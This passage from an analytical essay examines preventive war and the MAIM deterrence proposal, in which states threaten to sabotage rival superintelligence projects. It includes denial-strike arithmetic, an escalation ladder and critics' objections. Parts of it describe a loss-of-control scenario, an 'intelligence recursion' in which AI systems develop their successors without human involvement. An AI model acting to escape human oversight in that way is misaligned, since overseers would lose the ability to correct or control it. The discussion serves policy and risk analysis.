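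Uncertainty can also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know in advance how power will shift and has them estimate the shift from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than earlier models predicted. The effect of uncertainty can depend on what a state is unsure about. A state that sees its rival growing but can't tell how far the growth will go has some reason to wait for a better estimate. But if it suspects a hidden program, waiting may give the rival time to finish it.

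### When a denial strike pays

Levy lists what a government should consider before striking a rival that is about to cross a military threshold, as Israel did when it attacked Iraqi and Syrian nuclear facilities: how likely the strike is to work, how long the rival would need to rebuild, and how likely and how damaging a response would be. Levy warns that if the rival could rebuild within a few years, the benefit may be too temporary to justify the risk.

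A simple rule combines these considerations. Like the threshold for striking first, it is only an illustration. A denial strike pays when

s × (r0 − r1) × L > K.

Here, s is the chance that the strike works. The rival's chance of gaining a decisive advantage is r0 if nobody interferes and r1 if a successful strike delays it. L is what the attacker would lose if the rival gained that advantage, and K is the expected loss from the retaliation and war that the strike might bring.

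Suppose a strike has a 60 percent chance of working (s = 0.6) and, if it works, cuts the rival's chance of a decisive advantage from 30 percent (r0 = 0.30) to 15 percent (r1 = 0.15). If L is 100, the expected gain is 0.6 × 0.15 × 100, or 9. The strike fails the test if K is 10, which could represent a one-in-ten chance of a war as bad as the outcome the attacker is trying to avoid.

Small changes in the estimates can reverse the answer. With s at 0.7, the gain is 10.5 and the strike passes. If the rival would recover quickly, so that r1 is 0.25, the gain falls to 3. All of these inputs are forecasts, so a government that already wants to attack can easily produce numbers that support an attack.

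The value of r1 also depends on what happens during the delay. The attacker might catch up, build defenses or negotiate an agreement. If it does none of these, the rival will eventually finish its program, and r1 will be close to r0.

A strike that passes the test may still be the wrong choice. Levy notes that the preventive motive weakens if a state has other ways to protect itself, such as finding allies or building up its own forces. Suppose the attacker could reduce r0 from 0.30 to 0.20 by spending 5 on its own defenses. That would gain it 10, for a net gain of 5. The strike would bring a net gain of only 1, even if K were as low as 8.

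The rule leaves out the chance that the rival is about to attack, which determines whether to strike first under the C1/C2 threshold. The expected gain here would still be 9 if the rival had no missile crews on duty. Proof that the rival has no plans for war would therefore make the strike less attractive only if it also changed the attacker's view of what the rival would do with a decisive advantage.

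A successful denial strike doesn't reduce retaliation the way a successful disarming strike does, so the attacker faces much the same K whether or not the strike works. In the example, the attacker has a 40 percent chance of running that risk and gaining no delay.

### Minutes in a crisis, years in a power shift

A power shift usually takes months or years, while a government in a crisis may have minutes to judge a radar report or a few days to judge whether troop movements mean war. During a shift, a state can arm, look for allies, bargain and revise its forecasts. It may decide that the shift won't last, as Levy believes Britain did when it chose to appease Germany in the 1930s. A government that postpones a preventive strike can usually reconsider when the next intelligence estimate arrives, but one that waits during a real attack may not get another chance.

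Powell nevertheless finds the same mechanism in both kinds of war. If a state keeps negotiating when it could attack, it gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts the odds against it just as the rival's growth would. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe the choice as striking first or letting that advantage pass to the opponent. By the same arithmetic, if states are patient and war destroys a fifth of the benefits, war becomes certain when attacking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

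The remedies differ, though. Missile submarines remove most of the advantage of striking first, but they don't stop the rival's economy or laboratories from growing. The submarines help against a long-term shift in power only if they will still be able to retaliate after it.

A very fast shift in power can force a government to decide on a preventive strike almost as hurriedly as it would in a crisis. Levy suggests that speed matters for two reasons. Leaders who can't tell how far a rival will rise may treat a rapid rise as a sign of a large one, and a rapid rise leaves them less time to arm, find allies or reach an agreement. Suppose a rival needs only three weeks to go from rough equality to a capability that could destroy the other state's retaliatory forces. A government that spends those weeks waiting for better information may lose its ability to hit back, so its decision would be driven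 partly by the same fear of being disarmed that governments feel in a crisis.

The attack would still be preventive, because it would target a capability that the rival didn't yet have. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence. The essay calls the danger "pre-emptive war", although a war to stop such a development would be preventive. The distinction nearly disappears only if the rival is likely to attack as soon as the new capability is ready, because fearing a stronger rival would then be almost the same as fearing an imminent attack.

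The rising state can reason this way too. If it expects a preventive strike within three weeks, it has a reason to attack first, and its own motive would be preemptive. Before the First World War, German leaders feared that Britain would repeat against Germany its 1807 attack on the Danish fleet at Copenhagen. Levy notes that most historical studies focus on the state considering a preventive attack and neglect its rising rival, including whether the rival thinks about "preempting the preventer".

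## The case that vulnerable AI projects deter each other

A state that fears a stronger rival may attack it. But if the rival expects the attack, it may decide not to build what would provoke it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based MAIM on that possibility. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers.

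Hendrycks and colleagues published their strategy in March 2025. A few months earlier, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that such a program relied on China waiting for the United States to dominate it, and they expected China to try to stop the project instead.

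### A danger with or without control

Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it might invent weapons that give it a "strategic monopoly". For instance, the rival might find nuclear submarines, track mobile missile launchers or build a missile defense that could stop retaliation. They distinguish this from "subnuclear dominance", in which new drones or cyberweapons give a state a sweeping advantage but its rivals' nuclear deterrents still work.

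If the rival loses control of its superintelligence, everyone is in danger, including the rival and its allies. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about what they call an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. They imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. They think that starting such a process at full speed would probably lead to loss of control.

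Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments in an AI race would accept this risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They think officials afraid of falling behind might tolerate a chance of disaster above 10 percent.

A government can therefore feel threatened whether or not it thinks its rival's engineers can control a superintelligence, because it may be dominated if they succeed and face a catastrophe if they fail. But it must believe that superintelligence is achievable fairly soon. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers who lack concrete evidence are likely to dismiss the prospect as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely but also weaken the threat behind MAIM.

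Promises would do little to calm a government that feared a rival's superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that the United States would use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite his article in discussing why leaders might take preventive action. They also note that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the rise of the Soviet Union.

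### Projects that are hard to hide and hard to protect

The next step in the argument is that rivals could find and disrupt a large AI project. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said nobody could run a secret Manhattan Project today because satellites would detect a trillion-dollar data center in the desert and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared.

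In Debs and Monteiro's model, the threat of preventive war reliably deters a military investment only if the other side can see the investment. A satellite photograph shows that a data center exists but reveals much less about what its chips are doing. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies a key assumption of the deterrence argument, which is that there is some level of AI progress that rivals can detect and interrupt before superintelligence arrives.

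A state could try to protect its project by putting the data center deep underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data center and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be difficult, and expanding the site later to hold ten times as many chips would be nearly impossible. Burial also offers little protection against hackers or disloyal employees, and rivals could still sabotage the site during construction or threaten something unrelated to AI.

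### Why a government might not start

If rivals have both the motive and the means to stop a project, a government should expect them to do so and may never begin. A simplified calculation, with invented numbers, shows how likely sabotage would have to be. Suppose that a government values AI dominance at 100 and that the project costs 20. If q is the chance that rivals stop the project, building pays when

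(1 − q) × 100 > 20.

The government builds unless it thinks the chance of sabotage is at least 80 percent. If it also sees a 20 percent chance of losing control of the finished AI, at a loss of 100, completing the project is worth only 60 on average (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100). A 67 percent chance of sabotage is then enough to deter it.

Sabotage also becomes more likely as the number of rivals grows. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that a state should expect to lose its project if even one rival finds the risk unacceptable. If three rivals each have an independent 40 percent chance of stopping the project, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 78 percent. That would deter only the government that fears losing control.

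A government may also want superintelligence mainly to keep its rival from getting it first. Suppose this motive accounts for 25 of the 60. If the rival also expects sabotage and stays out of the race, only 35 remains, and the project is no longer worth pursuing once the chance of sabotage exceeds about 43 percent. A weaker threat can therefore deter each side if both face it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the result as a reciprocal slowdown, because mutual deterrence slows a state's own development as well as its adversary's, while a state in a race tries to slow only its adversary.

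Critics object that a determined government may build anyway, because abandoning the project would leave it almost as badly off as losing the project to sabotage. In the example, the only difference is the 20 it would have spent.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the possible responses as a ladder with five levels:

1. espionage
2. covert sabotage
3. overt cyberattacks
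4. physical attacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them
5. broader hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI

Espionage damages nothing, but a government can use it to learn whether it has any reason to go further. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and they say they are not calling for attacks on other countries' AI facilities. They compare their work to that of Cold War researchers who studied mutual assured destruction without advocating nuclear war.

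The lower levels matter because a threat deters only if the builder thinks its rivals would carry it out. Under the rule for denial strikes, an attack is worthwhile when s × (r0 − r1) × L exceeds K, the expected loss from the retaliation and war it might cause. Suppose an early project has a 10 percent chance of producing a decisive advantage (r0), and a successful attack would cut that to 5 percent (r1). With s at 0.6 and L at 100, the attack gains 3. If bombing the data center has a K of 10, the builder can reasonably assume that nobody will do it, but a threat of covert sabotage with a K of 2 is believable.

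If the project then begins an intelligence recursion, its chance of producing a decisive advantage might rise to 60 percent. Halving that chance gains 18, so the builder now has to take the threat of bombing seriously as well.

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without putting numbers on it. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, rather than let the other gain a decisive strategic advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's leading AIs were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

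### Keeping the threat clear and the projects exposed

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last on its own, so they propose several measures to keep it from turning into a race or a war.

Each side should know what would provoke sabotage and how the response might escalate, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a larger war. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article on the strategy published in TIME the same week, urges the United States to make clear that it would respond to any destabilizing AI project, especially one aimed at superintelligence.

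Hendrycks and Khoja propose treating an intelligence recursion as a red line, but they consider "AGI" too vague to be one. They would still leave some ambiguity because they think deterrence can work without a precise threshold. Their example is the American power grid, which no rival has taken down with a cyberattack even though nobody has said exactly how destructive an attack would have to be to provoke nuclear retaliation. But a government knows when it is attacking a power grid, whereas a developer could move gradually from AI-assisted to fully automated research and cross the line without meaning to.

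More fundamentally, communication matters because a government can't be deterred by a threat it has never considered. The March 2025 paper claims that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Hendrycks was more cautious in his interview with Frazier that month, saying he was describing where the world might be later rather than how China was thinking at the time. On that account, governments already had the means of sabotage but did not yet share an expectation of it.

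Developers should build large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with many of their missile silos. An attack would then endanger fewer civilians and be less likely to start a wider war. A remote location also makes the threat of attack more believable, since a government would hesitate longer if the attack would cut off power to a city.

Rivals need enough transparency to distinguish a project that might produce superintelligence from a data center that runs consumer services, or they might attack both. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage gives governments leverage to demand inspections, and they cite the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights over member states' territory. They also suggest that AI systems might one day inspect code on site and, to protect the developer's secrets, report only whether the developer was following the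 rules. In time, states might agree on a joint off-switch to stop a dangerous project together instead of sabotaging it separately.

**No hardening.** Hendrycks and colleagues want an understanding that states won't fortify their largest data centers. The proposal draws on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defenses against each other's missiles. Each accepted that it would remain exposed to retaliation, because a state that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. In the calculation above, strong fortifications would reduce q, and a project that wasn't worth starting when q was 80 percent might become worth starting at 30 percent.

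Fortification could also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. If rivals saw a state spending several years on an underground data center, they would have a reason to strike before it was finished, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumors of hardening could cause alarm. *Against racing to AGI* argues that protecting projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, but not against missiles, would be dangerously unstable, because rivals could then threaten only the most violent response.

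Hendrycks and colleagues argue that deterrence also depends on who takes part. They want strict controls on AI chips because clear red lines do little to restrain an extremist group or reckless government that has enough chips for its own dangerous project.

### Nuclear deterrence and MAIM compared

Hendrycks chose the name MAIM largely as an allusion to MAD, or mutual assured destruction. In the interview, he said he meant the analogy to point to shared vulnerabilities, which states also have in their power grids and financial systems. The two arrangements differ in what they deter and in where the attack comes.

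| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **Act deterred** | A nuclear attack | A project that could give one state AI dominance |
| **Threatened response** | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of the project, possibly including an attack on its data centers |
| **What must survive for the threat to hold** | Enough of the defender's nuclear forces to retaliate after an attack | The rivals' ability to find and disable the project, which requires the project to stay vulnerable |
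| **Who moves first** | One state attacks, and the other retaliates | One state builds, and a rival makes the first attack |

Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate if attacked. Under MAIM, a state threatens to attack a rival that may not have attacked anyone. Successful deterrence prevents attacks in both cases, but under MAIM it also keeps both sides from building the project.

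*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a formal reason why the response to an AI project might have to come so early. Its nuclear example concerns a state deciding whether to strike first for some prize. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, D the damage if it doesn't, and I the cost of making the attempt. Striking pays only if the prize is worth more than

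[I + (1 − π) × D]/π.

With I at 10 and D at 1,000, a strike that is 90 percent likely to disarm the rival is worthwhile if the prize is worth more than about 122. If the chance is only 10 percent, the prize has to be worth more than 9,100. As in the C1/C2 model, secure retaliatory forces make it safe to wait.

The paper finds no such protection in a race to AGI. It assumes that whoever builds AGI first and keeps control of it will dominate the loser so completely that the loser can't retaliate. On that assumption, a threat to respond after the project succeeds wouldn't deter it, so any penalty has to come before the project is finished.

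Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two arrangements work differently. They write that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation", although TIME's article had used the word "retaliation", and they compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They call this "preemption", but by RAND's definitions it is prevention.

They also argue that MAIM doesn't depend on the victim knowing who attacked. A government that expects somebody to disable its project has a reason not to start it, even if it would never learn which rival was responsible. A nuclear power, by contrast, has to know who attacked it in order to retaliate.

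Hendrycks and colleagues expect MAIM to add to nuclear deterrence, not replace it. They describe it as "an additional shared vulnerability", in which superpowers that can already destroy each other could also disable each other's AI projects. Nuclear forces discourage the victim of sabotage from answering with an all-out attack, since it would suffer the same in return, but they also give the saboteur a reason to keep its own attack limited.

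MAIM could also help preserve nuclear deterrence. If a superintelligence could locate submarines or design an effective missile defense, a rival state might lose its second-strike capability even if no one attacked its weapons. By stopping or delaying that AI, the state would protect its ability to deter a nuclear attack.

### Deterring a project by threatening to attack it

Threats of preventive attack can still deter, because a threat can discourage a government from building a data center just as it can discourage one from crossing a border. If the government gives up its project because it expects to lose it, it has been deterred without an attack, mainly through deterrence by denial. The danger of a wider war adds some deterrence by punishment.

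Such successes are much harder to count than failures, because a government that never starts a project seldom explains why, while a failure ends in an attack or a finished weapon.

Others have made proposals similar to MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called for an international moratorium on advanced AI development whose members should, as MIRI quotes him, "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, provides for "Protective Actions" against states that try to build superintelligence. The commentary says military action should be a last resort after diplomacy has failed, and should stop once the threat is gone. It says the draft mentions force openly because deterrence is central to the agreement and works better when the incentives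 are clear.

Under a treaty like this, states agree in advance on what is forbidden and when they may use force. In the basic form of MAIM, each state decides for itself whether a rival's project is too dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that verification will gradually make the arrangement more like a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary governments would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations.

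*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more optimistic about voluntary restraint. It agrees that a country building superintelligence would probably cause a conflict with its adversaries, but argues that no state would want to build it if it had even limited trust that the others would hold back too. An agreement would then probably not need military enforcement. This depends on governments seeing superintelligence as a danger to themselves, and the draft treaty keeps force available against any that see it as a prize.

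Rivals that threaten sabotage also have to convince a government that they will leave its ordinary AI services alone. If it expects them to sabotage its data centers whatever it does, it gains nothing by holding back and may as well build as fast as it can. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a further reason for patience. They don't want the standoff to last for decades, and they hope it will eventually give way to a slow, jointly supervised effort to develop superintelligence, with states sharing the benefits.

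The leading state may also have to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could lower the risk of preventive war by showing that it would not threaten its adversaries' existence, even if it had AI systems that would let it overwhelm them. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a rival would believe such an assurance, and Fearon's argument supports them, because a state with that much power could change its mind. But even a partly convincing assurance might help. In the example of the early project, a rival that thought the United States somewhat less likely to abuse its lead would expect a smaller loss, L. If L fell from 100 to 60, covert sabotage would gain the rival only 1.8, less than its cost of 2.

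## The case that attacks on AI compute are preventive war

If a government threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project and the project continues, the government must decide whether to attack. Most critics of MAIM treat this as a decision about whether to start a preventive war. A data center that is still training an AI doesn't protect its owner from nuclear attack today, and destroying it wouldn't destroy the owner's missiles. The attacker would be acting on a forecast of what the finished AI might do. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of Cold War deterrence. He says the superpowers kept the peace because neither could launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM would make the threat of such strikes permanent.

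Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, accept part of this description, since they compare sabotage to American efforts against Iran's nuclear program. But they reject the suggestion of aggression. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is unilateral and coercive, and that a state threatening to stop it is defending itself.

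International law usually accepts self-defense only against an imminent attack, so this reply depends on treating a rival's project as an imminent threat, as Hendrycks and Khoja do. That treatment is easier to accept for an AI already designing its successors than for a half-built data center.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, restates MAIM as three claims: that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, that China would therefore sabotage the American project, and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. If each claim had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be only about 34 percent. A critic can therefore cast doubt on the conclusion without refuting any of the claims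 outright.

### Drawing a line

Under nuclear deterrence, everybody can recognize the act that would bring retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that AI development has no such clearly recognizable act. A developer approaches superintelligence through many small advances, and its rivals would have to decide which of them went too far. They call this a "salami slicing problem", because a state can reach its goal through steps that are each too small to fight over.

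The rule for denial strikes shows how this could happen. Suppose a project passes ten milestones, each of which raises the rival's chance of a decisive advantage by three percentage points, and an attack can undo only the latest one. If L is 100, even an attack that is certain to succeed gains only 3, so a government facing a K of 10 would not attack. If it reasons the same way at every milestone, the rival's chance rises by 30 points in total, although preventing the whole increase would have gained 30, which is more than K.

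Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a red line, the intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human involvement. They think rivals would clearly have grounds to disrupt it. They add that if other communication fails, rivals can use early acts of sabotage to warn a government that it has gone too far. But covert sabotage is a poor signal, because a developer whose training run keeps failing may blame its own engineers.

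David Abecassis, who wrote *Refining MAIM* for MIRI, objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, recursion takes months to years to reach superintelligence. If the shorter estimate is right, they think inspections could help governments commit to an earlier line with a wider margin of safety.

However, an earlier line would be harder to defend with force, because attacking a less advanced project removes less danger. A government that moves its line earlier gains time, but its rival has less reason to fear an attack.

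### Seeing what the rival is doing

Satellites can find a large data center, but Wildeford and Delaney doubt that rivals' AI projects will always be so visible. Developers might spread training over many sites or hide it underground. Even when a project is in the open, outsiders may misjudge how dangerous its AI is. Jason Ross Arnold raised a similar concern in AI Frontiers, an online publication that Hendrycks edits. As Hendrycks and Khoja summarize it, governments can't observe each other's AI development well, and a sudden jump in capability could surprise them.

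In a passage that Mazarr quotes, Rehman and colleagues expect governments under that uncertainty to watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and they warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has secretly begun a recursion. Intelligence analysts would raise the alarm 80 percent of the time if it had, and 20 percent of the time if it hadn't. An alarm would then be right only about 31 percent of the time (0.08/0.26), and a government that attacked on every alarm would hit rivals that had not begun a recursion more than twice as often as rivals that had. If inspections cut the rate of false alarms to 5 percent, an alarm would be right about 64 percent of the time.

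Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of war, but they argue that it would do so in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least includes proposals for transparency and verification. The numbers support them on the value of inspections, but their claim that MAIM adds no danger of its own is harder to accept. A government that has promised to sabotage threatening projects has to decide what to do about each alarm. A developer that expects sabotage also has a motive to hide its work, which makes the alarms less reliable.

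Hendrycks and Khoja expect the pressure to have the opposite effect. They argue that states won't rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that a deterrence regime would supply one. Whether states accept probably depends largely on what they get in return. The owner of an ordinary data center has a reason to admit inspectors if their reports protect it from attack, but secrecy looks safer if the reports mainly help a rival choose targets.

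### Believing the threat

Rehman and colleagues also doubt that either superpower could carry out the threat. According to Mazarr's summary, they argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja argue instead that the most advanced projects are vulnerable because their enormous data centers are hard to bury, security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block chip supply chains for months or years.

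Both sides could be right, because they are describing different tasks. A state trying to wreck a rival's entire AI industry would face hundreds of targets, but one trying to interrupt a single training run might face only a few. An attack on a single run is easier to threaten, though it may not delay the rival for long.

Wildeford and Delaney think governments might not take a threat to strike data centers seriously, even if the means to carry it out existed. Most people see training an AI model as normal business and launching missiles at a data center as outrageous. American leaders might think a Chinese threat was a bluff, and Chinese leaders might not recognize a decisive AI advance until it was too late.

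Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials come to understand the technology, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also say that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects or prepare to disrupt them, because that is their job. This makes espionage and covert sabotage believable. It adds much less credibility to the threat of bombing, because political leaders would have to order the attack and might still think of AI as a commercial product.

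A government would also have little reason to carry out the threat if its rival's lead didn't matter much. Wildeford and Delaney noted in 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States. China might also steal the weights of the leading American model, and either country might protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate even against a state with superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could become enormous if the leader began a recursion during that time. The dispute therefore depends less on the size of today's gap than on how much a recursion would speed up research.

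Finally, Rehman et al. and Abecassis object that a determined government might believe the threat and build anyway. Mazarr adds that the threat could push governments to hurry, because a side that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could block the attack.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja lower the standard for success. They argue that even if a state is determined to build superintelligence, threats tied to especially risky methods might steer it toward safer ones. They add that the state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it fortified its sites and refused to negotiate despite repeated warnings, its rivals would have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions.

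The point about costs is sound, but the inference about intentions is weaker. A government that wanted only to keep its laboratories running would also fortify them after several acts of sabotage, so its rivals could mistake the effect of their own threats for evidence of an aggressive plan.

### A victim with nuclear weapons

Neither Iraq nor Syria could retaliate with nuclear weapons when Israel attacked their nuclear facilities, but the leading AI powers could. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, in which the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. A Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project could therefore risk nuclear war, and a missile strike would probably carry a greater risk. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

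The strike in the original example had an expected gain of 9, on a scale where domination by the rival counts as a loss of 100. If nuclear war would be as bad as domination, the rule for denial strikes justifies the strike only if its chance of causing nuclear war is below 9 percent. If nuclear war would be twice as bad, the limit falls to 4.5 percent. A covert operation might stay below that limit, but few leaders could be confident that bombing would.

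Hendrycks and Khoja object to judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation, and note that mutual assured destruction has worked even when its assumptions did not fully hold. They would rely on an agreed escalation ladder to keep any response limited, and they consider sabotage a proportionate answer to an attempt to gain complete power.

Anonymous sabotage may still deter, as they argue, but it could make escalation worse. A nuclear-armed government that loses its most important project without knowing who attacked it must still decide whether to retaliate, and it might strike the wrong country. An escalation ladder could limit the damage if both sides read it the same way. But the victim decides whether an attack on its data centers counts as limited, and it may disagree with the attacker.

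Hendrycks and Khoja also concede, in line with the critics' view, that a nuclear power with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. They see this as a danger of superintelligence that MAIM could reduce. In such a case, sabotage would be milder than the war that might otherwise start, so comparing MAIM with peaceful development would overstate its danger.

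### How likely a preventive attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, tried to judge how serious the danger of preventive war is. They assume that rapid progress toward AGI continues and ask what would follow politically. RAND's published version gives four main variables:

1. what kind of shift in the balance of power a state expects
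2. how well different preventive strategies would work
3. what those strategies would cost
4. whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger

The first three correspond roughly to parts of the rule for denial strikes. The expected shift determines what the attacker stands to lose, effectiveness covers both how likely the strike is to work and how much danger it removes, and cost is K. The fourth variable reflects the same concern as Fearon's commitment problem. Two friendly states could go through the same shift in power without fighting, because neither would expect the other to exploit it.

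A state that is behind has less reason to attack if AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because it still has time to catch up. According to RAND, quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and think the first state to adopt AGI will keep its lead.

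Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios for preventive attack and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. That is plausible because a leader would have to believe simultaneously that the shift in power was decisive and irreversible, that enemies would use it to destroy his country, and that force could stop the shift without starting a general war that destroyed the country anyway.

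They also found that a preventive war is relatively more likely when a state is trying to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent a rival from gaining one. In the more likely case, the leader attacks a rival that is about to catch up. This is nearly the reverse of MAIM, in which a lagging state threatens the leader.

One possible explanation is that the leader has better information and less to fear. It already knows that AGI works and what it can do, while a state trying to stop the first AGI must act on a forecast. The leader may also be able to use its AI to carry out the attack and weaken the response. Suppose the leader would lose 60 if its monopoly ended, less than the 100 a lagging state might lose by being dominated. If a strike has an 80 percent chance of working, and success would cut the rival's chance of catching up from 80 to 50 percent, the expected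 gain is 14.4 (0.8 × 0.3 × 60), which passes the test if K is 8. The lagging state's strike in the earlier example gained only 9 and fails if K is 10.

The numbers are invented, and a leader with an overwhelming advantage might get its way by threats alone. But the result points to a problem for MAIM. If governments came to accept sabotage as a legitimate response to dangerous AI projects, the leading state could use it to keep others from catching up and call this nonproliferation. Such an attack could be closer to conquest than to prevention, depending on what the leader intends to do with its monopoly.

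The published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions, but its abstract is worded differently in several places. For example, it refers to preventive "attacks" rather than preventive "war" when it compares preserving a monopoly with preventing one. "Attacks" better describes covert sabotage, which might never lead to open fighting. Neither abstract gives a figure for "low". A 1 percent chance of war between nuclear powers would be low and still alarming, and the finding that the risk is greater in one case than the other would be true if the chances were 2 percent and 1 percent.

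The low estimate may also depend on what leaders believe. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sees a dilemma, because most people would want policymakers to understand how powerful AI could become, but if RAND is right, leaders who fully believed this would be more willing to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think many American national security analysts already understand the stakes, and they assume Chinese analysts do too. If they are right, the threat of sabotage is more credible than critics think, but one reason to expect peace is weaker.

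### Accounts that see more danger

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, starts from the usual reason for racing, which is that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the others. If American leaders believe this, they should expect Chinese leaders to believe it too and to consider attacking before the United States finishes. So the better the argument for racing, the more likely the race is to provoke a war.

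This contradicts Burdette and Demelash less directly than it might seem. Katzke and Futerman describe what would follow if governments accepted the case for racing, while Burdette and Demelash's low estimate leaves room for governments to doubt it. Katzke and Futerman also think shared danger gives rivals a reason to cooperate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, explores a similar possibility with game models, in which dangers such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

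Rendall and colleagues are more worried about war than Burdette and Demelash are, although they also see reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Their October 2026 paper separates the fear of a first strike from the motive for preventive war. The fear of a first strike is that AI could help a state find or block its rival's nuclear forces. They report Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. But leaders who wrongly feared a first strike might still be quick to launch in a crisis.

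They discuss preventive war against AI projects, asking whether a state would attack a rival's program to avoid falling behind, and they raise the same problems of feasibility and nuclear risk as MAIM's critics. A government could fear falling behind without fearing for its nuclear deterrent, or the reverse. It might trust its submarines completely and still fear a rival's economic and technological lead, or it might see no prospect of superintelligence but worry that existing AI could help an enemy track its submarines.

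Rendall and colleagues add that a race could also lead to war without a deliberate preventive attack. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count planes and missiles, so two rivals may each expect to win a war against the other. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack has already compromised its forces. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so an AI race would also make the existing dispute there more dangerous.

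They doubt that China is currently racing for superintelligence, at least in public, and argue that the United States should avoid provoking it to start. If they are right about China, the immediate risk is lower, since a state that isn't close to superintelligence gives its rivals little to attack. But a badly judged American threat could then help start the race it was meant to control.

### Surviving an attack instead of threatening one

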